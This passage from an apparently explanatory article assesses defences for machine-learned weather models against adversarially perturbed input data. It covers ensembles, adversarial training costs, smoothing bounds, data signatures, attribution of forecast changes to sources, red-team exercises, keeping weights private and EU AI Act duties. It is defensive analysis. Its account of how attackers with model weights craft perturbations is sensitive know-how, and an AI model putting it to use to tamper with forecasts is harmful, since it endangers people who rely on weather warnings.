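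Several learned models offer less protection than their number suggests. Mahendran and colleagues argue that an attacker may be unable to find a change that fools all of them while staying within natural noise. An attacker who has the weights of all the models can optimise against them together, however. Suppose the attacker wants the same shift in M models whose gradients are equally long and have a cosine similarity of *c* with one another. If the models respond linearly, the required perturbation grows by the factor:

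√(M / (1 + (M − 1)c))

With four unrelated gradients, the perturbation has to be twice as long, but with a similarity of 0.5 it has to be only 1.26 times as long. Keeping the weights of at least one model private would help more, because the attacker could not include that model in the calculation.

An ensemble from a single learned model is an even weaker check on the data, because a false pattern in a shared analysis can shift all its members. Mahendran and colleagues suggest that a wide spread among members might indicate low confidence, but this would help only if the attack succeeded in some members and failed in others.

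### Making the model harder to steer

Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand calculated changes by including them in its training data. At each training step, an inner search looks for the perturbation that does most harm, and the developer then adjusts the weights *w* to reduce the resulting error:

minimise over w the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here *x* is the input, *y* the correct forecast and L the error. Training takes about 11 times as much computation with an inner search of ten gradient steps, and about 51 times as much with 50 steps, as in the GenCast attack. Imgrund and colleagues think this would probably require too much computation for the leading weather models or reduce their accuracy too much.

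The closest test so far, *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023), compared a model for individual wind farms with one that uses weather maps to forecast the wind power output of a whole region. The wind-farm model was robust even without adversarial training, which improved it only marginally. The regional model was very vulnerable until adversarial training made it far more robust. The training slightly reduced both models' accuracy on normal data. The regional result is encouraging because weather maps have many input values, as global weather models do, but these networks forecast power output, not the evolution of the atmosphere.

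A sticker on a road sign should not affect a network that reads signs, because the sign's meaning stays the same. In weather forecasting, however, a small change to the atmosphere can determine whether a storm forms, and so change the correct answer *y*. If developers train a weather model to give the same forecast despite such changes, its forecasts will also fail to respond to real observations that should change them. Mahendran and colleagues therefore advise using only perturbations that target known weaknesses, where the forecast changes strongly but should not. To find those cases, developers need to know how the forecast should change, which would probably take many runs of a physics-based model from altered starting states.

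Smoothing is another option. The centre adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model each time and averages the results. For some kinds of forecast, this comes with a mathematical guarantee, called a certified bound. Let *p* be the smoothed probability of an event, such as hurricane-force wind over a city, and let σ be the standard deviation of independent Gaussian noise at every input value. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can raise the probability to at most:

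Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ)

To guarantee that an attacker cannot raise a probability of 1% above 50%, the standard deviation of the smoothing noise must be at least the length of the attacker's perturbation divided by 2.33. GenCast reads about 10 million values, so a perturbation with 4% of the strength of the background error has a length of about 126 times that error's standard deviation. The smoothing noise would therefore have to be about 54 times as large as the background error, which would destroy the forecast. With less noise, averaging might still weaken some attacks, but the guarantee would put almost no limit on their effect.

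Imgrund and colleagues confirm that no weather model with certified robustness exists yet. As a more practical step, they ask developers to test new models against attacks like theirs and to report the results along with forecast accuracy. This could favour designs that attackers can mislead only with larger perturbations, which are easier to detect, though it would not prevent attacks.

### Securing and selecting the data

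Digital signatures can protect readings on their way to the centre. The instrument or its ground station uses a secret key to calculate a code from each message, and the centre checks that the code matches the message. If someone alters the message without the key, the check fails. If someone caused the Paris spikes by warming the air around the sensor, a signature would not have exposed them, because the station would have signed a true measurement of warm air. Signatures also don't protect against a satellite operator who falsifies the data before signing them.

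To protect computer systems, Mahendran and colleagues recommend access controls, encrypted processing of satellite data and protection of supercomputers. They describe ECMWF's approach as "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, with its data-centre network divided into separate security zones. These measures are the main obstacle to an intruder editing the analysis directly. They require money and staff time but do not reduce forecast accuracy.

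Imgrund and colleagues suggest that users with critical needs, such as military and space operations, should rely exclusively on trusted and carefully validated sources. This excludes some attackers but makes every forecast less accurate. In the earlier example with thermometers, the expected error of the analysis is:

1/√(1/σb² + N/σo²)

Using five thermometers instead of ten raises the error from 0.53 °C to 0.67 °C, an increase of 25%. The user would get a less accurate forecast every day to guard against a rare event, and an intruder may still have access to a trusted source. A centre could instead run a second, less accurate forecast from trusted data and use it only for comparison. This would also make the comparison between models more independent, since the two forecasts would no longer share all their data.

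If a forecast looks suspicious, the centre can rerun it without one data source at a time. A false storm that depends on one satellite should disappear when that satellite's data are left out. Running the learned model takes little computing, but each rerun also needs a new analysis, and the data assimilation that produces it takes far more. The centre could do fewer reruns by leaving out all of one operator's satellites at a time.

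The gradient gives a faster estimate. The contribution of source *s* to a change in the forecast quantity is approximately:

Δq_s ≈ (Kᵀg)_s · (o − b)_s

The subscript means that the sum covers only that source's observations. Some centres already use similar calculations to judge how much each instrument improves their forecasts. If one satellite accounted for nearly all of a sudden increase in forecast wind, the centre would know to check that satellite's data. An attack spread over several sources would be harder to trace. An instrument whose data has not been tampered with can also account for most of a change when it is the first to observe a developing storm. None of the attack studies has tested these methods on its own perturbations.

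### Red teams, forecasters and shared reports

Mahendran and colleagues recommend red-teaming alongside conventional penetration tests. In red-teaming, an organisation asks a group to attack its systems so that it can find weaknesses before real attackers do. They cite the 2025 taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which notes the lack of standard benchmarks for attacks on a model's inputs. The taxonomy also leaves open whether developers can ever fully resolve the conflict between security and performance.

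A forecasting centre would learn most from inserting false readings into a copy of its observation stream. A red team would control the data from one satellite or a few stations, and the data would pass through the centre's real quality control and data assimilation. The centre could then measure how far the forecast moved, which alarms went off, and what share of the attack's effect survived assimilation. That share is the most important missing number. The centre already has the software, but the exercise would take staff time and a good deal of computing.

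Human forecasters are another safeguard. Arif and colleagues expect a meteorologist to detect a crude attack from the way different variables diverge. A forecaster would probably also question the altered heat-wave forecast, which put summer temperatures around the North Sea at 5 to 10 °C. The missing rain in the altered Cyclone Amphan forecast would be much harder to spot. In Paris, weather enthusiasts noticed the spikes because they knew what the afternoon had been like. Agencies that cut forecasting staff as they automate would lose some of this protection.

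Reports of possible problems have to reach everyone who uses the data. A station operator who notices a strange reading may not know which forecasts depend on it, and a forecasting centre investigating a strange forecast may be unaware that a station reported a break-in. Sharing such reports quickly, and confidentially where necessary, would let each organisation check its own systems.

The OECD's AI incident monitor analyses news articles about harm and risks from AI, so it cannot alert a forecasting centre to tampering that nobody has yet made public. It can record public controversies, as in its entry *AI Weather Forecasts at Risk Due to US Data Cuts* (2026), which covers warnings that cuts to American data collection could make NOAA's learned models less reliable.

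### Should agencies keep the weights private?

All the published attacks relied on access to the model's weights, and Imgrund and colleagues say that withholding the weights of future models would significantly hinder an attacker. Withholding weights would be less effective for a model fine-tuned from a public one, since the attacker could use the public version as a surrogate. Developers also cannot recall weights already downloaded.

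Openness also has security benefits. Outside researchers found these weaknesses because they could download GenCast, GraphCast and FourCastNet, and the same access would let them test defences. Mahendran and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security. They add that someone who knows how to calculate an attack usually still has to break into a system to carry it out.

A centre could compromise by publishing a model's design and an older set of weights while keeping the current operational weights private for a time. How much this would help depends on how well attacks developed on the older weights work against the current ones, which nobody has measured for weather models.

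### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act sets security requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand a system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. These attacks include manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. An adversarially perturbed weather analysis closely fits the description of such an input.

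These articles do not generally bind weather services. According to Mahendran and colleagues, the Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because issuing weather warnings is a matter for sovereign states. A more direct reason is that the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include weather forecasting. The list does include safety components in electricity supply, so a company that built a learned forecast into such a component might have to comply.

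The duties for high-risk systems have also been delayed, to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Since the Act leaves weather services largely free to decide for themselves, Mahendran and colleagues make four voluntary recommendations:

- Draw up codes of conduct for AI in meteorology that cover cybersecurity and human oversight.
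- Adopt methods that explain a model's forecasts, and evaluate how well these methods work.
- Keep monitoring and improving the measures that detect and prevent attacks.
- Tell users about these explanation methods and security practices.

They also suggest external audits and security certification, and they have written practical guidelines that could serve as a model for the codes. The recommendations set no minimum standard, such as how large a perturbation a model should withstand or how quickly a centre should detect one. An agency could follow all four recommendations without testing its system against a calculated attack.

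ECMWF, NOAA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather and climate, do not appear to have published rules on adversarial changes to the input of learned weather models. Mahendran and colleagues say that ECMWF's ten-year strategy puts renewed emphasis on cybersecurity, but their own recommendations are not ECMWF policy. WMO runs a pilot project on AI forecasts for the next few hours. WMO's *Forecasting the Future* does not list resistance to tampering among the project's aims, which are to compare the skill of such forecasts, study their practical value and delivery, and help developing countries use them.

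### Should agencies delay using learned models?

Imgrund and colleagues argue that agencies should delay large-scale use of learned weather models unless they can fully trust the data sources. Their reasons are that the attack works, the variance test rarely detects it, and no certifiably robust model is available. Mahendran and colleagues call attacks "mostly theoretical" and stress the access and sustained effort an attacker would need. They do not ask for a delay, but they warn that even the possibility of an attack could damage public trust.

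Each side relies on an assumption it has not tested. Imgrund and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls one satellite could produce the necessary pattern in the analysis, and they infer from the failure of one statistical test that detection is unlikely to work. Mahendran and colleagues give weight to the lack of known attacks, but a centre that cannot detect an attack would not report one. They also say that finding such perturbations for physics-based models is too demanding to be feasible. That is reasonable for an outsider without the model or its adjoint, but Hoffman and colleagues found such perturbations for simulated hurricanes more than twenty years ago.

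No agency could meet the condition of full trust, because its analyses draw on about 100 satellites and many other instruments that belong to different countries. Physics-based models use the same observations, so delaying learned models would not keep false data out of forecasts. The main benefit of a delay would be to deny attackers a model whose gradients take little computing power to calculate. ECMWF's learned ensemble, NOAA's AIGFS and DWD's AICON have all become operational since Imgrund and colleagues first published their findings in April 2025.

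The argument for delay is stronger for two further steps that no major centre has yet taken. Retiring the physics-based model would remove both an independent forecast and the background that quality control relies on. Switching to a model that reads observations directly would let an attacker with the weights calculate which false readings to insert without knowing the assimilation system. Before either step, a centre could require a red-team exercise with its own data stream. If the exercise showed that assimilation removes most of an attack's effect, that would support Mahendran and colleagues' view of present systems, but it would also be a reason to keep assimilation.
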